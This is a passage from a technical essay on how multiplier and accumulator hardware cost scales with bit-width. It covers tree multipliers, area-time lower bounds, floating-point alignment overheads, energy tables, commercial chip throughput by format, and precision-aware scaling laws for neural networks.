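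The other improvement is to add the rows in a tree. A Wallace tree, which Chris Wallace proposed in 1964, splits the rows into groups of three and turns each group into two numbers with the same sum, working on all the groups at once. This reduces 32 rows to 22, then 15, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and finally 2 in eight steps, while adding them one after another takes 30. Both approaches use 30 row-wide adders, because each adder reduces the number of rows by one. Luigi Dadda's 1965 version postpones some additions and saves a few adders.

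No arrangement can save many more full adders. Reducing the n² bits in the rows to the 2n bits of the answer takes at least n² − 2n full adders, or 960 at 32 bits, by the same counting of bits as in ACE. A tree mainly saves time, but its wiring is more complicated. In Paul and Seidel's layouts, the area of a tree multiplier grows as n² log n, slightly faster than the square.

### Wide multipliers from narrow ones

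The square also appears when a wide multiplier is an assembly of narrow ones. In two-bit pieces, 13 is 3 × 4 + 1 and 11 is 2 × 4 + 3, so

13 × 11 = (3 × 2) × 16 + (3 × 3 + 1 × 2) × 4 + (1 × 3) = 96 + 44 + 3 = 143

This takes four 2-bit multiplications. Multiplying by 16 and 4 only requires shifting bits. In the same way, four 4-bit multipliers make an 8-bit one, and sixteen make a 16-bit one. Doubling the width takes four times as many multipliers, plus some shifting and adding.

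*Bit Fusion* (Sharma, Park and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural-network accelerator based on this principle. Its basic unit multiplies two 2-bit numbers. In each clock cycle, a block of sixteen units can do one 8-bit by 8-bit multiplication, four 4-bit by 4-bit ones or sixteen 2-bit by 2-bit ones. It can also do four 8-bit by 2-bit multiplications, so the number per cycle is inversely proportional to the product of the widths even when they differ.

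Supporting several operand widths takes extra circuitry, because every level of assembly needs its own shifters and adders. Sharma and colleagues compared their combined block with a design in which each 2-bit multiplier works alone and takes four cycles to multiply two 4-bit numbers. Each unit in that design needs a shifter and accumulator wide enough for the largest supported operands. When the design supported 16-bit numbers, these parts took up about 90% of its area, and sixteen units needed 3.5 times the area of the combined block.

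Getting the numbers into the multiplier is another constraint. One 8-bit multiplication has 16 input bits, four independent 4-bit multiplications have 32, and sixteen 2-bit ones have 64. Sharma and colleagues limited their blocks to sixteen units partly for this reason. Sixty-four units could do a 16-bit multiplication in one cycle, but feeding them would require 128-bit-wide memory reads, so their design spreads a 16-bit multiplication over four cycles.

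*Bitwise Systolic Array Architecture for Runtime-Reconfigurable Multi-precision Quantized Multiplication on Hardware Accelerators* (Liu, Ullah and Kumar, 2026) describes a simpler kind of multiplier with fixed-width inputs. Each 8-bit input can hold two 4-bit numbers. The circuit multiplies the first number in one input by the first in the other, and the second by the second, which leaves two of its four small multipliers unused. Halving the operand width therefore doubles the multiplication rate instead of quadrupling it, so linear weighting fits this kind of multiplier better than product weighting.

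An ordinary 8-bit multiplier that can't be split into narrower ones gains nothing from narrower operands. Liu and colleagues report that, on such hardware, a small digit classifier with 8-bit numbers throughout took 137.7 microseconds per image, while one with a mixture of 1-, 2-, 4- and 8-bit layers took 131.1. They attribute the small gain to moving less data.

### Faster multiplication algorithms

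Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that multiplication doesn't require n² steps. Karatsuba's algorithm starts from the same split into halves but replaces the two middle multiplications with one. In the example, it computes 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × 3 = 3 as before. It then multiplies the sums of the halves, (3 + 1) × (2 + 3) = 20, and subtracts 6 and 3 to get the middle term, 11. Doubling the width therefore triples the number of multiplications instead of quadrupling it. The work grows as n^1.585, the rate that *Introduction of the Residue Number Arithmetic Logic Unit With Brief Computational Complexity* (2015) gives for the algorithm. At that rate, going from 4 bits to 32 would multiply the work by 27 instead of 64.

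At 4 bits, though, Karatsuba's method needs 17 one-bit products, one more than long multiplication. The sums 4 and 5 are three bits wide, so the last multiplication takes nine one-bit products, and the other two take four each. The method also needs two additions beforehand and two subtractions afterwards. On a rough count, one round of Karatsuba uses about 50% more full adders than long multiplication at 8 bits and 8% more at 16 bits. At 32 bits it uses about 9% fewer, but the extra steps make the circuit slower.

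In 2019, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reduced the growth to n log n, which many computer scientists believe is the best possible. Their algorithm uses Fourier transforms in many dimensions, and the published version uses this method only for numbers with at least 2^(1729¹²) bits. Older methods based on Fourier transforms work on numbers of practical size, such as those with many thousands of digits, but aren't useful for a neural network's operands.

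### Trading area for time

A shift-and-add multiplier uses a single row-wide adder once for each row, instead of adding the rows in separate circuits. For 13 × 11, it adds 13, then 26, then nothing, then 104, over four clock cycles. The circuit's area and the time it takes each grow linearly with operand width, so their product still grows with the square of the width.

For a chip that has many multiplications to do, the relevant measure is this product of area and time. Multipliers that are half as large and half as fast give the same number of operations per second from the same total area, because twice as many fit. A serial design can therefore be small without reducing the total area needed for a given throughput.

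At 8 bits, a shift-and-add multiplier may not be much smaller than a Wallace-tree multiplier. *A Logic-Reuse Approach to Nibble-based Multiplier Design for Low Power Vector Computing* (Chowdhury and Rahman, 2026) compared circuits that multiply sixteen 8-bit numbers by a common factor. The shift-and-add circuit took 128 cycles and the Wallace-tree circuit took one, although the Wallace-tree circuit was only about 22% larger. The paper's own design processes the common factor four bits (a nibble) at a time, so it needs two cycles per product, or 32 in all. It was the smallest of the circuits, with about half the area of the Wallace-tree circuit, but the two differed much more in speed than in area.

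Could a better circuit avoid the square altogether? Brent and Kung (1981), in *The area-time complexity of binary multiplication*, proved limits that apply to any flat chip with wires of a minimum width. If A is the area and T is the time for one multiplication, then

A × T² ≥ c₁ × n² and A × T ≥ c₂ × n^1.5

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the technology but not on n. Abelson and Andreae had independently published a similar result for A × T² in 1980, under more restrictive assumptions.

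The first limit comes from the need to move bits across the chip. Multiplying by a power of two shifts a number, so every multiplier must be able to shift. Suppose we draw a line across the chip that leaves about half of the upper output digits on each side. For at least one shift distance, a number of bits proportional to n must cross this line. The line's length, C, limits how many wires can cross it, so the crossing takes at least a constant times n/C. If we draw the line at right angles to the chip's longest dimension, the chip's area is at least C²/2. The area multiplied by the square of the time is therefore at least a constant times n². The proof has to cover every arrangement of inputs and outputs, because the designer can choose where numbers enter and leave the chip. *A Characterization of Rings Where a Linear Transformation and Its Inverse* (2026) sets out this requirement for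 this whole family of arguments.

The second limit also uses the fact that a multiplier's area A must be at least proportional to n, since it has to store part of its input until the rest arrives. Multiplying this by the first limit gives A² × T² ≥ n³, apart from constants, and taking the square root gives A × T ≥ n^1.5.

How heavily to weight width depends on which of the two limits applies. If a single multiplication must finish in a fixed time, the first limit requires the area to grow at least with the square of the width. But a chip that does many independent multiplications can use slower circuits, and then only the second limit applies. If designs could reach that limit at ordinary widths, a 32-bit multiplication would require about 23 times the area-time product of a 4-bit one, rather than 64 times.

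Brent and Kung sketched a circuit that comes close to the second limit, with area proportional to n log n and time proportional to √n × log n. It uses Fourier transforms, and they expected it to be difficult to build. They knew of no practical design in which area multiplied by time grew more slowly than n². In the serial multipliers used in signal processors at the time, area and time were each proportional to n. Quadratic growth therefore describes the circuits that people use at 4 to 32 bits, though it is not a theoretical minimum.

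### One bit at a time in software

An ordinary processor can also save time by using narrower operands. For example, if the one-bit weights are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the one-bit activations are 1, 1, 0, 1, a single AND instruction gives the four products 1, 0, 0, 1. Counting the ones gives their sum, 2. A register holds many bits, so one AND instruction can do many of these multiplications at once.

For wider numbers, Umuroglu and Jahre (2017), in *Streamlined Deployment for Quantized Neural Networks*, split the operands into layers of single bits, the method that Zhang and colleagues later described for binary hardware, and run one pass for each pair of layers. With w-bit weights and a-bit activations, this takes w × a passes. Their measurements on one core of a mobile processor are close to what the number of passes predicts:

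| Weight bits × activation bits | Passes | Measured rate, billion operations per second | 150 divided by the number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 × 2 | 2 | 77 | 75 |
| 1 × 3 | 3 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 34 | 37.5 |
| 2 × 3 | 6 | 23 | 25 |

This directly demonstrates product weighting at widths of one to three bits, where the ACE and ACEv2 comparisons had no data, but it applies to a machine that works on single bits. The same core reached 22 billion operations per second with its built-in 8-bit multiplication, so the bit-by-bit method is faster only when w × a is 6 or less. At 8 × 8 bits it would take 64 passes and, by the same rule, reach about 2.3 billion operations per second. *Quantized Neural Network Inference with Precision Batching* (2020) makes a similar point about the method's overhead and instead combines all the activation layers into one large matrix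 multiplication.

For a whole network, the speedup was smaller than the product rule suggests. Umuroglu and Jahre ran a version of AlexNet with 1-bit weights and 2-bit activations in most layers. The product of the widths was 32 times smaller than with 8-bit arithmetic, but the network ran only 3.5 times as fast. The first and last layers still used 8-bit multiplication and took a third of the reduced run time.

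### Floating-point multipliers

In floating-point multiplication, the hardware multiplies the significands but only adds the exponents. The number of one-bit products is therefore the square of the significand width, counting the implicit leading 1.

| Format | Total width squared | Significand width squared |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1,024 | 576 |
| FP16 | 256 | 121 |
| BF16 | 256 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 64 | 16 |
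| FP8 (E5M2) | 64 | 9 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 16 | 4 |
| INT8 | 64 | 64 |
| INT4 | 16 | 16 |

An FP32 multiplication counts as 64 FP4 multiplications if we square total width, and as 144 if we square significand width. FP16 and BF16 are both 16 bits wide, but FP16 multiplication needs nearly twice as many one-bit products. BF16 needs the same number as INT8, and E4M3 the same number as INT4. A BOP count based on the total width of a floating-point number therefore overstates the size of the multiplier it needs.

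However, the significand rule leaves out several steps. In the earlier example of 3.25 × 1.5, the exact product of the significands is 10.0111 in binary. This has two digits before the point, so the hardware normalizes it by shifting it one place to the right, giving 1.00111, and adding 1 to the exponent. The hardware then rounds to four digits, giving 1.010. Normalizing the product of two ordinary numbers never takes a shift of more than one place.

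Addition requires much longer shifts. To add 0.75 to 5, the hardware first has to align the binary points. In binary scientific notation, 5 is 1.010 × 2² and 0.75 is 1.100 × 2⁻¹, so the hardware shifts the significand of 0.75 three places to the right. Subtracting 4.5 from 5 needs no alignment because the exponents are equal, but the result is 0.001 × 2², and the hardware has to shift its significand three places to the left to restore the leading 1. An adder for 24-bit significands must support shifts of up to about 24 places in either direction.

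A circuit that can shift by any distance needs a lot of area and time because of its wiring. Brent and Kung's first limit relies only on a multiplier's ability to shift, so it applies to floating-point addition, which requires shifting too. They point out that this is why floating-point adders need so much more area and time than integer adders. The BOP formula counts an addition by its width alone, so it underestimates floating-point additions.

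These extra steps can outweigh the savings from the smaller significand. By the significand rule, an FP32 multiplier should be a little over half the size of a 32-bit integer multiplier, but Karbachevsky and colleagues found that their FP32 multiplier took up about eight times the area of the integer one. They used an open-source floating-point design and a commercial fixed-point one, so some of the difference may come from how well each was optimized.

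At very low precision, the addition can easily take much more computation than the multiplication. An FP4 multiplication has four one-bit products, while adding the result to an FP32 running sum scores 192 under the ACEv2 formula. But the hardware doesn't have to do a full FP32 addition for every product. FP4 values are multiples of 0.5 with a magnitude of at most 6, so their products are multiples of 0.25 with a magnitude of at most 36, and each fits in a 9-bit integer. A circuit can shift each product by at most four places, add 32 of them exactly in a 14-bit integer accumulator, and convert only the total to FP32.

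## How closely do real circuits and chips follow the square?

Karbachevsky and colleagues tested the square rule by synthesis, in which design software builds a circuit from a chip manufacturer's library of logic cells and reports its area. They used a 28-nanometre process. Their circuit performs nine MACs at once, enough for a 3×3 filter on one channel, with weights and activations of the same width, b. For widths up to 16 bits, the area in square micrometres is very close to

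A = 12.39b² + 86.07b − 14.02

They conclude that halving the width cuts the area by about a factor of four, but their formula gives a smaller reduction. Its second term covers parts whose area grows in proportion to width, such as the adders that sum the nine products. Below about 7 bits, this term is larger than the squared term. The squared term accounts for 70% of the area at 16 bits and 38% at 4 bits.

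| Change in width | Saving by product of widths | Saving by BOPs, with additions | Saving in fitted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits to 8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 8 bits to 4 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

Going from 8 bits to 4 therefore gives a saving about midway between the factor of 2 from linear weighting and the factor of 4 from product weighting. The BOP formula is more accurate than either because it includes the additions, though it still slightly overstates the saving.

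Karbachevsky and colleagues also fitted area directly to BOPs and got A = 1.694 × BOPs + 153.46. The constant is a very small part of the area of a 16-bit unit but 29% of the area of a 4-bit one. Some of the circuits in this fit had unequal operand widths, such as 4 and 2 bits or 16 and 14, but the widths never differed by more than two bits. The fit is therefore weak evidence about more unequal widths, such as an 8-bit number times a 1-bit number.

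For larger arrays of these units, area stayed proportional to BOPs across two orders of magnitude, but most of that range came from adding units. Changing their width between 4 and 8 bits accounted for only a factor of about three. In the same data, BOPs predicted the area of a new design to within 5%, while the sum of the widths predicted it to within 15%.

The 32-bit integer multiplier takes up 1,489 square micrometres, and the 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up 11,786. The integer multiplier is about as large as nine complete 8-bit MACs, which is reasonably close to the sixteen 8-bit multiplications that product weighting would give. The eightfold gap between the two multipliers is unusually large. In older figures for a 45-nanometre process, a floating-point multiplier is only 2.2 times the size of an integer one, so much of the gap probably comes from the open-source floating-point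 design.

### Energy per operation

Those older figures come from a 2014 talk by Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and Emer and colleagues reproduce them. In 2021, Google's chip designers published energies for a 7-nanometre process in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*. Zhang and colleagues used both sets to test ACE. Energies are in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

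| Operation | Energy at 45 nm | Area at 45 nm (µm²) | Energy at 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 | 0.007 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 | 0.03 |
| FP16 addition | 0.4 | 1,360 | 0.16 |
| FP32 addition | 0.9 | 4,184 | 0.38 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 | 0.07 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 | 1.48 |
| BF16 multiplication | not listed | not listed | 0.21 |
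| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 | 0.34 |
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 | 1.31 |

If energy and area follow the square of the bit-width, going from 8 bits to 32 should increase both 16-fold for integer multiplication. The energy increases 15.5-fold at 45 nanometres and 21-fold at 7 nanometres, and the area increases 12-fold. For integer addition, the expected increase is fourfold, and the actual increases are between 3.3-fold and 4.3-fold.

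Floating-point multiplication can test whether to square the total width or the significand width. From FP16 to FP32, squaring the total width predicts a factor of 4, and squaring the significand width predicts 4.8. The area grows by a factor of 4.7, close to the significand rule, but the energy grows by a factor of only 3.4 at 45 nanometres and 3.9 at 7 nanometres. BF16 and FP16 have the same total width, but a BF16 multiplication uses 38% less energy, compared with the 47% reduction predicted by the significand rule. The significand rule fails when comparing BF16 with INT8. Both need an 8-bit by 8-bit multiplier, but the BF16 operation uses three times as much energy because it also has to handle exponents, normalization and rounding.

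The square is a good approximation for a multiplication alone between 8 and 32 bits, but it is less accurate for a full multiply-accumulate (MAC). At 45 nanometres, an 8-bit multiplication followed by a 32-bit addition takes 0.3 picojoules, a third of it for the addition. If the square held down to 4 bits, the multiplication would take a quarter as much energy (0.05 picojoules), but the MAC would still take half as much (0.15 picojoules) because the addition would be unchanged.

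Moving the operands also takes energy, roughly in proportion to their width. In Horowitz's figures, reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory takes 5 picojoules, more than multiplying two 32-bit integers, and reading them from main memory takes 640. In the talk *ML*, Jouppi (2024), one of the designers of Google's AI chips, estimated that computation used about a third as much energy as in 2014, while on-chip memory access used about the same amount. The energy that scales linearly with width has therefore become a larger share of the total.

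### Accumulators below 8 bits

Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues looked at narrower integers by counting how many bits flip between 0 and 1 during a MAC, since flipping bits accounts for most of the power that depends on the calculation. For random signed numbers of b bits and an accumulator of B bits, they found

multiplier flips = 0.5b² + b

accumulator flips = 0.5B + 2b

They checked the model against a gate-level simulation of a 5-nanometre circuit. With the usual 32-bit accumulator, it gives the following counts.

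| Operand width | Multiplier | Accumulator | Total per MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 40 | 32 | 72 |
| 4 bits | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 2 bits | 4 | 20 | 24 |

Going from 8 bits to 4 exactly halves the total, as expected under linear weighting, but going from 4 bits to 2 cuts it by only a third.

At 4 bits, the largest part of a MAC's 36 flips is the 16 at the accumulator's input, which come from how hardware represents negative numbers. In a 32-bit two's-complement format, 3 is thirty zeros followed by 11, and −3 is thirty ones followed by 01. If one product is 3 and the next is −3, 31 of the 32 input wires flip. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues avoid this by summing the products of positive and negative weights separately and subtracting one sum from the other at the end. The upper wires then stay at zero, and a 4-bit MAC takes 24 flips instead of 36.

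When they tested operands of different widths, the flips inside the multiplier depended only on the wider operand, so an 8-bit by 2-bit multiplication took 37 flips in total, compared with 40 for 8 by 8. Weighting by the product of the widths would give a saving of 75%. The result is for signed numbers in a conventional multiplier with two equally wide inputs, where a narrow negative number fills the unused upper bits with ones. It means that pairing a wide weight with a very narrow signal saves little on ordinary hardware, although a circuit built for 8 by 2 bits would have far fewer gates.

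Precision-scalable designs such as Bit Fusion have a similar overhead. *Taxonomy and Benchmarking of Precision-Scalable MAC Arrays Under Enhanced DNN Dataflow Representation* (2021) compares many such arrays and finds that the 2-bit multipliers use a small fraction of the energy. In some arrangements, the output registers and accumulation adders use most of it.

### Alignment in small floating-point formats

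In floating point, the part of a multiplier that multiplies the significands takes up a smaller share of its area as the format gets narrower. In *Jack Unit*, Noh, Kim and colleagues (2025) synthesized multipliers in a 65-nanometre process and found that this part took up 73% of the area of a BF16 multiplier but 54% of an FP8 one. If it shrank by the full factor of four that the square predicts, the whole multiplier would have shrunk by a factor of about 3, not counting any circuitry for addition.

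Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, also modelled the addition. They estimated the area and energy of matrix-multiplication hardware by counting its logic cells and applying per-cell values from a manufacturer's library. The formats are block-scaled, meaning that 32 numbers (16 in the 4-bit case) share a scale factor. The figures in the table are relative to FP8 at the same number of operations per second.

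| | 8-bit | 4-bit | Saving from halving the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point area | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Floating-point energy | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Integer area | 0.79 | 0.38 | 2.1 |
| Integer energy | 0.63 | 0.34 | 1.9 |

All four savings are close to 2, even though the multiplier itself becomes four times smaller in both the integer and the floating-point case.

The main reason in the floating-point case is the shifting that aligns the products before addition. A shifter consists of rows of multiplexers, small circuits that each pass on one of two inputs. One row shifts by one place or not at all, the next by two places or not at all, then four, and so on, so a shifter for n-bit numbers needs about n × log₂(n) multiplexers. Chen and colleagues set n to 24 for FP8 and 10 for FP4. For each MAC, their formulas then give these cell counts:

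| Format | Multiplier | Adder | Alignment shifter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 (E4M3) | 16 | 24 | 110 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 10 | 33 |
| INT8 | 64 | 16 | none |
| INT4 | 16 | 8 | none |

The cells differ in size, so adding the counts in a row doesn't give an area. But the counts do show why INT8 hardware can be 21% smaller than FP8 hardware and use 37% less energy, even though its multiplier has four times as many cells.

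Scale factors also reduce the saving at 4 bits. In the 8-bit formats, the scale is a power of two, so applying it takes only two 8-bit integer additions per block of 32. The 4-bit formats use more precise scales, which take two floating-point multiplications per block of 16. The model leaves out registers and wiring and assumes that all cells switch equally often, so its ratios are estimates.

In *MIAO*, Wong, Rakela and colleagues (2026) used synthesis in a 16-nanometre process to estimate how much hardware the accumulator needs in a systolic array. A systolic array is a grid of small processing elements. Each element multiplies an activation by a stored weight, adds the product to the sum from the row above and passes the result down. When the operands were narrow and the sums were kept in BF16, accumulation took up about 65% of the array's area.

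They then narrowed the accumulators for FP8 operands and measured the effect on perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts text less well. The two parts of the table have slightly different baselines because the significand tests used a 5-bit exponent.

| Change to the accumulator | Array area | Energy | Perplexity, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored significand bits, 7 to 5 | −12.7% | −13.9% | +0.05 |
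| Stored significand bits, 7 to 3 | −22.4% | −24.5% | +2.20 |
| Exponent bits, 8 to 5 | −2.6% | −0.9% | 0.00 |
| Exponent bits, 8 to 4 | −2.9% | −3.1% | +0.07 |

Removing four significand bits saves nearly eight times as much area as removing four exponent bits. A wider significand requires a wider alignment shifter, adder and normalizer, whereas a wider exponent mainly affects the small circuits that compare and subtract exponents. *Is Finer Better?* (2026) reports a similar result for scale factors in a 4-nanometre design, where an extra exponent bit changed neither the multiplier's hardware requirements nor the width of the later adders. Weighting floating-point operations by total width therefore overweights exponent bits in both addition and multiplication.

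Wong and colleagues also gave the early rows narrower accumulators than the later ones, because early sums are smaller. This cut the array's area by 32% to 39% and increased perplexity by at most 1.6% across six language models. The overhead of wide accumulators is therefore partly conventional, and reducing it could let the whole circuit keep more of the multiplier's saving.

They report that a 16-by-16 array takes 0.471 square millimetres for FP8 and 0.441 for FP4, only 6% less. But their cost model is based on the widths of the product and the accumulator, so it may miss savings inside the multiplier. Their energy estimates for the whole accelerator are harder to explain with any rule based on bit-width. The estimates fall from 4.19 picojoules per operation for FP8 to 1.12 for a 6-bit format and 0.91 for FP4, so nearly all of the reduction comes from removing the first two bits.

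### Scaling, registers and control

Any feature added to a very small MAC is large by comparison. *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types* (2026) proposes a 4-bit format called IF4 and compares its MAC with a plain FP4 one. Slightly wider internal paths and one extra floating-point multiplier increased the area by 67% and the power by 28%. The paper argues that the increase would be much smaller on a real graphics chip, which already has circuitry for several formats. That is probably right, but it also means this circuitry makes a real 4-bit unit larger than the minimal one a width rule describes.

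The chip area that scale factors add depends on how many numbers share each factor and where the hardware applies it. In *FlexPosit*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2026) modelled a 32-by-32 array at 16 nanometres. If small groups of weights have their own scales, every processing element may need a rescaling unit, which adds 32% to the area. If each column has one scale, one unit per column is enough and adds less than 1%.

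Registers and control logic take up space as well. *MAC units for a 2x2 int8 systolic array on Tiny Tapeout* (2026) measures this on a very small chip with four 8-bit MAC units. Replacing the arithmetic with a placeholder reduced the synthesized area from 54,000 to 30,000 square micrometres, so the arithmetic took up about 45%. Even if 4-bit arithmetic were four times smaller, the chip would shrink by only a third unless the other parts shrank too. Test and control logic would take a smaller share of a large commercial chip, but large chips also need space for big memories and networks that move data.

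### Peak rates of commercial chips

Manufacturers publish peak rates for each number format, which show how much speed a chip gains from narrower operands. The table gives rates in trillions of operations per second for dense matrices. (Advertised figures are often twice as high because they assume that half of the weights are zero.)

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Gain, 16 to 8 bits | Gain, 8 to 4 bits |
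|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 (2020) | 275 | 275 (INT8) | none | 1.0 | – |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 989 | 1,979 | none | 2.0 | – |
| NVIDIA Blackwell, GB200 version (2024) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | 2,307 | 4,614 | none | 2.0 | – |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 2,517 | 5,033 | 10,066 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra, GB300 version (2025) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
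| NVIDIA Rubin (2026, preliminary) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

In most cases, halving the operand width exactly doubles a chip's throughput. On those chips, throughput weighted by width is the same in every format, while throughput weighted by the product of the two operand widths halves each time the widths halve.

One reason is the supply of operands. An NVIDIA matrix instruction for FP16 multiplies a 16-by-16 matrix by a 16-by-8 one, which takes 2,048 MACs and 384 input numbers, or 6,144 bits. The FP8 version multiplies a 16-by-32 matrix by a 32-by-8 one, which takes 4,096 MACs. It has twice as many inputs, each half as wide, so it still reads 6,144 bits. Both versions add their products to 128 running sums.

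The same 6,144 bits could in principle supply four times as many MACs. A 32-by-16 matrix times a 16-by-16 one also has 768 inputs and takes 8,192 MACs. But it produces 512 running sums instead of 128, so the chip would need four times as much accumulator storage, and the accumulators already take up much of the circuit. Doubling the rate instead of quadrupling it avoids the need for this extra storage.

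Wiring is also a constraint. Like the blocks in Bit Fusion, Noh and colleagues' multiplier needs more input bits for four 4-bit multiplications than for one 8-bit multiplication, so half of its input wires are unused in 8-bit mode. In an array of 64 such units, the extra wiring added about 42% to the layout. Noh and colleagues avoided most of this increase by using fewer wires and sending wide inputs over several cycles.

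Chips also reuse the same circuits for several formats. Emer and colleagues describe a research chip, Envision, whose 16-bit multiplier can split into two 8-bit multipliers or four 4-bit ones. In 4-bit mode, as many as 192 of the multiplier's 256 adders are idle. Chen and colleagues consider an FP8 unit that can also process FP4 numbers, paired with a small FP4 unit. Together, the two units can do one FP8 operation or two FP4 operations at a time. Chen and colleagues chose this 1:2 ratio to match the available communication bandwidth, following NVIDIA's Blackwell.

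Even without these constraints, quadrupling the rate would take more silicon. Chen and colleagues estimate that a complete 4-bit MAC is about half the size of an 8-bit one, so the same area holds only about twice as many, which limits the gain to roughly a doubling. The gain could be larger between 16 and 8 bits, where the multiplier makes up more of the MAC.

Rubin seems to use some of that room. Its FP8 rate is 4.4 times its 16-bit rate, slightly more than the square of the width ratio. This doesn't show how much more circuitry a 16-bit operation needs, though, because NVIDIA could have reached the same ratio by giving FP8 more of the chip. Compared with Blackwell, the 16-bit rate increased by a factor of 1.6 and the FP8 rate by 3.5. For FP4 on Rubin, NVIDIA quotes 50,000 trillion operations per second for running models and 35,000 trillion for training them. The table uses the lower figure.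 Blackwell Ultra made a similar change at 4 bits, with an FP4 rate 50% higher than Blackwell's and no increase at 8 or 16 bits.

For the TPU v4, by contrast, Jouppi and Swing (2023) give a peak of 275 trillion operations per second for BF16 inputs with FP32 accumulation, and Google lists the same rate for INT8. The equal rates are consistent with the significand rule, although BF16 is twice as wide as INT8.

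On the H100, storage width seems to affect speed more than significand width does. NVIDIA's TF32 format has the same 11-bit significand as FP16 but occupies 32 bits in memory, and the H100 processes it at 495 trillion operations per second, half the FP16 rate. The relative speed of six-bit formats varies by chip. AMD's MI355X runs FP6 at its FP4 rate, while Blackwell runs it at its FP8 rate.

Rates can also differ greatly between two formats of the same width. The H100 and the GB200 version of Blackwell are as fast in INT8 as in FP8. Rubin's listed INT8 rate is only 250 trillion operations per second, one-seventieth of its FP8 rate, even though Chen and colleagues estimate that INT8 hardware is smaller and uses less energy than FP8 hardware. A chip's peak rate in a format depends on how much of the chip its designers gave to that format, as well as on the area and energy each operation needs.

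## Does a bit-operation buy the same capability at every precision?

Comparing two systems in bit-operations makes sense only if equal totals represent roughly equal useful work. Suppose an 8-bit machine and a 4-bit machine perform the same number of bit-operations per second under product weighting. The 4-bit machine then performs four times as many multiplications per second. If a task takes six times as many multiplications at 4 bits as at 8 bits, the 4-bit machine is slower at that task. Researchers can't change the precision of a brain, but they can train the same artificial neural network at several bit-widths and measure how well each version works.

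### Image classifiers at equal cost

Abdolrashidi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit*, ran an early version of this test on ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. They made nine sizes of the network by scaling the number of filters in each layer by factors from 0.5 to 2. They trained each size in BF16, in 8-bit integers, in 4-bit integers, and in 4-bit integers with 8-bit first and last layers. They plotted the accuracy of the 36 networks against their compute, counting only multiplications.

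They measured compute in two ways. The linear measure counts 16-, 8- and 4-bit multiplications as 16, 8 and 4 units, in line with the speeds of NVIDIA's A100 chip. The quadratic measure counts them as 16, 4 and 1, in line with the number of adders in a multiplier. Under both measures, the 4-bit networks with 8-bit first and last layers had the best accuracy for the compute they used. At the standard size, they classified 77.09% of test images correctly, compared with 77.43% for 8 bits and 76.65% for BF16. Going from 8 bits to mostly 4 lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points and reduced compute by roughly half under the linear measure, or three-quarters under the quadratic one.

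Rounding the numbers improved on BF16 because the rounding noise limited how much the network memorized its training set. The BF16 network had a lower error than the mostly 4-bit one on training images (0.633 against 0.762) but a higher error on new images (0.974 against 0.889). Large language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they probably gain less from such noise. The quadratic model also counts a BF16 multiplication as four times as many bit-operations as an INT8 one, although both need an 8-bit by 8-bit multiplier. The comparison between 8 and 4 bits doesn't have that problem.

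### A scaling law that includes precision

Language models allow a more systematic test because their performance follows scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs. The formulas predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A common form is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters (mostly weights), D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. Larger models and more data each reduce the loss, but never below E.

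Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added bit-width to this formula after training 465 small language models at 3 to 16 bits. They found that using fewer bits has much the same effect as having fewer parameters. Their law replaces N with an effective parameter count:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

P_w, P_a, and P_kv are the widths of the weights, the activations, and the cache where the model keeps intermediate results about earlier text. Each bracket is close to 1 for wide numbers and falls quickly for narrow ones. The actual fits also add a small constant to each exponent.

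For 8-bit weights, the fitted exponent is −8/2.67 + 0.30, which gives a bracket of 0.93. The bracket is 0.89 for activations and nearly 1 for the cache. Multiplying the three gives 0.83, so a model with a billion parameters performs like a full-precision model with 830 million. The same calculation gives about 610 million at 6 bits and 190 million at 4. Most of the loss at 4 bits comes from the activations, whose bracket is 0.33.

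These figures imply that equal bit-operations do not give equal capability. For the same bit-operations as a billion-parameter 8-bit model, linear weighting allows a 4-bit model with two billion parameters, trained on the same text. That model would have only 380 million effective parameters, less than half of the 8-bit model's 830 million. Product weighting allows four billion parameters at 4 bits, which would give 760 million effective parameters, still slightly fewer than the 8-bit model has.

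The law also gives a best width for training. Kumar and colleagues take training compute to be proportional to N × D × P, where P is the common width. With a fixed budget, the product of effective parameters and data is then proportional to the effective share of parameters divided by P. The best width maximizes this ratio, so it is the same for every budget. With their fitted constants it is 7 to 8 bits, but it would be between 5 and 6 bits if compute grew with P² instead.

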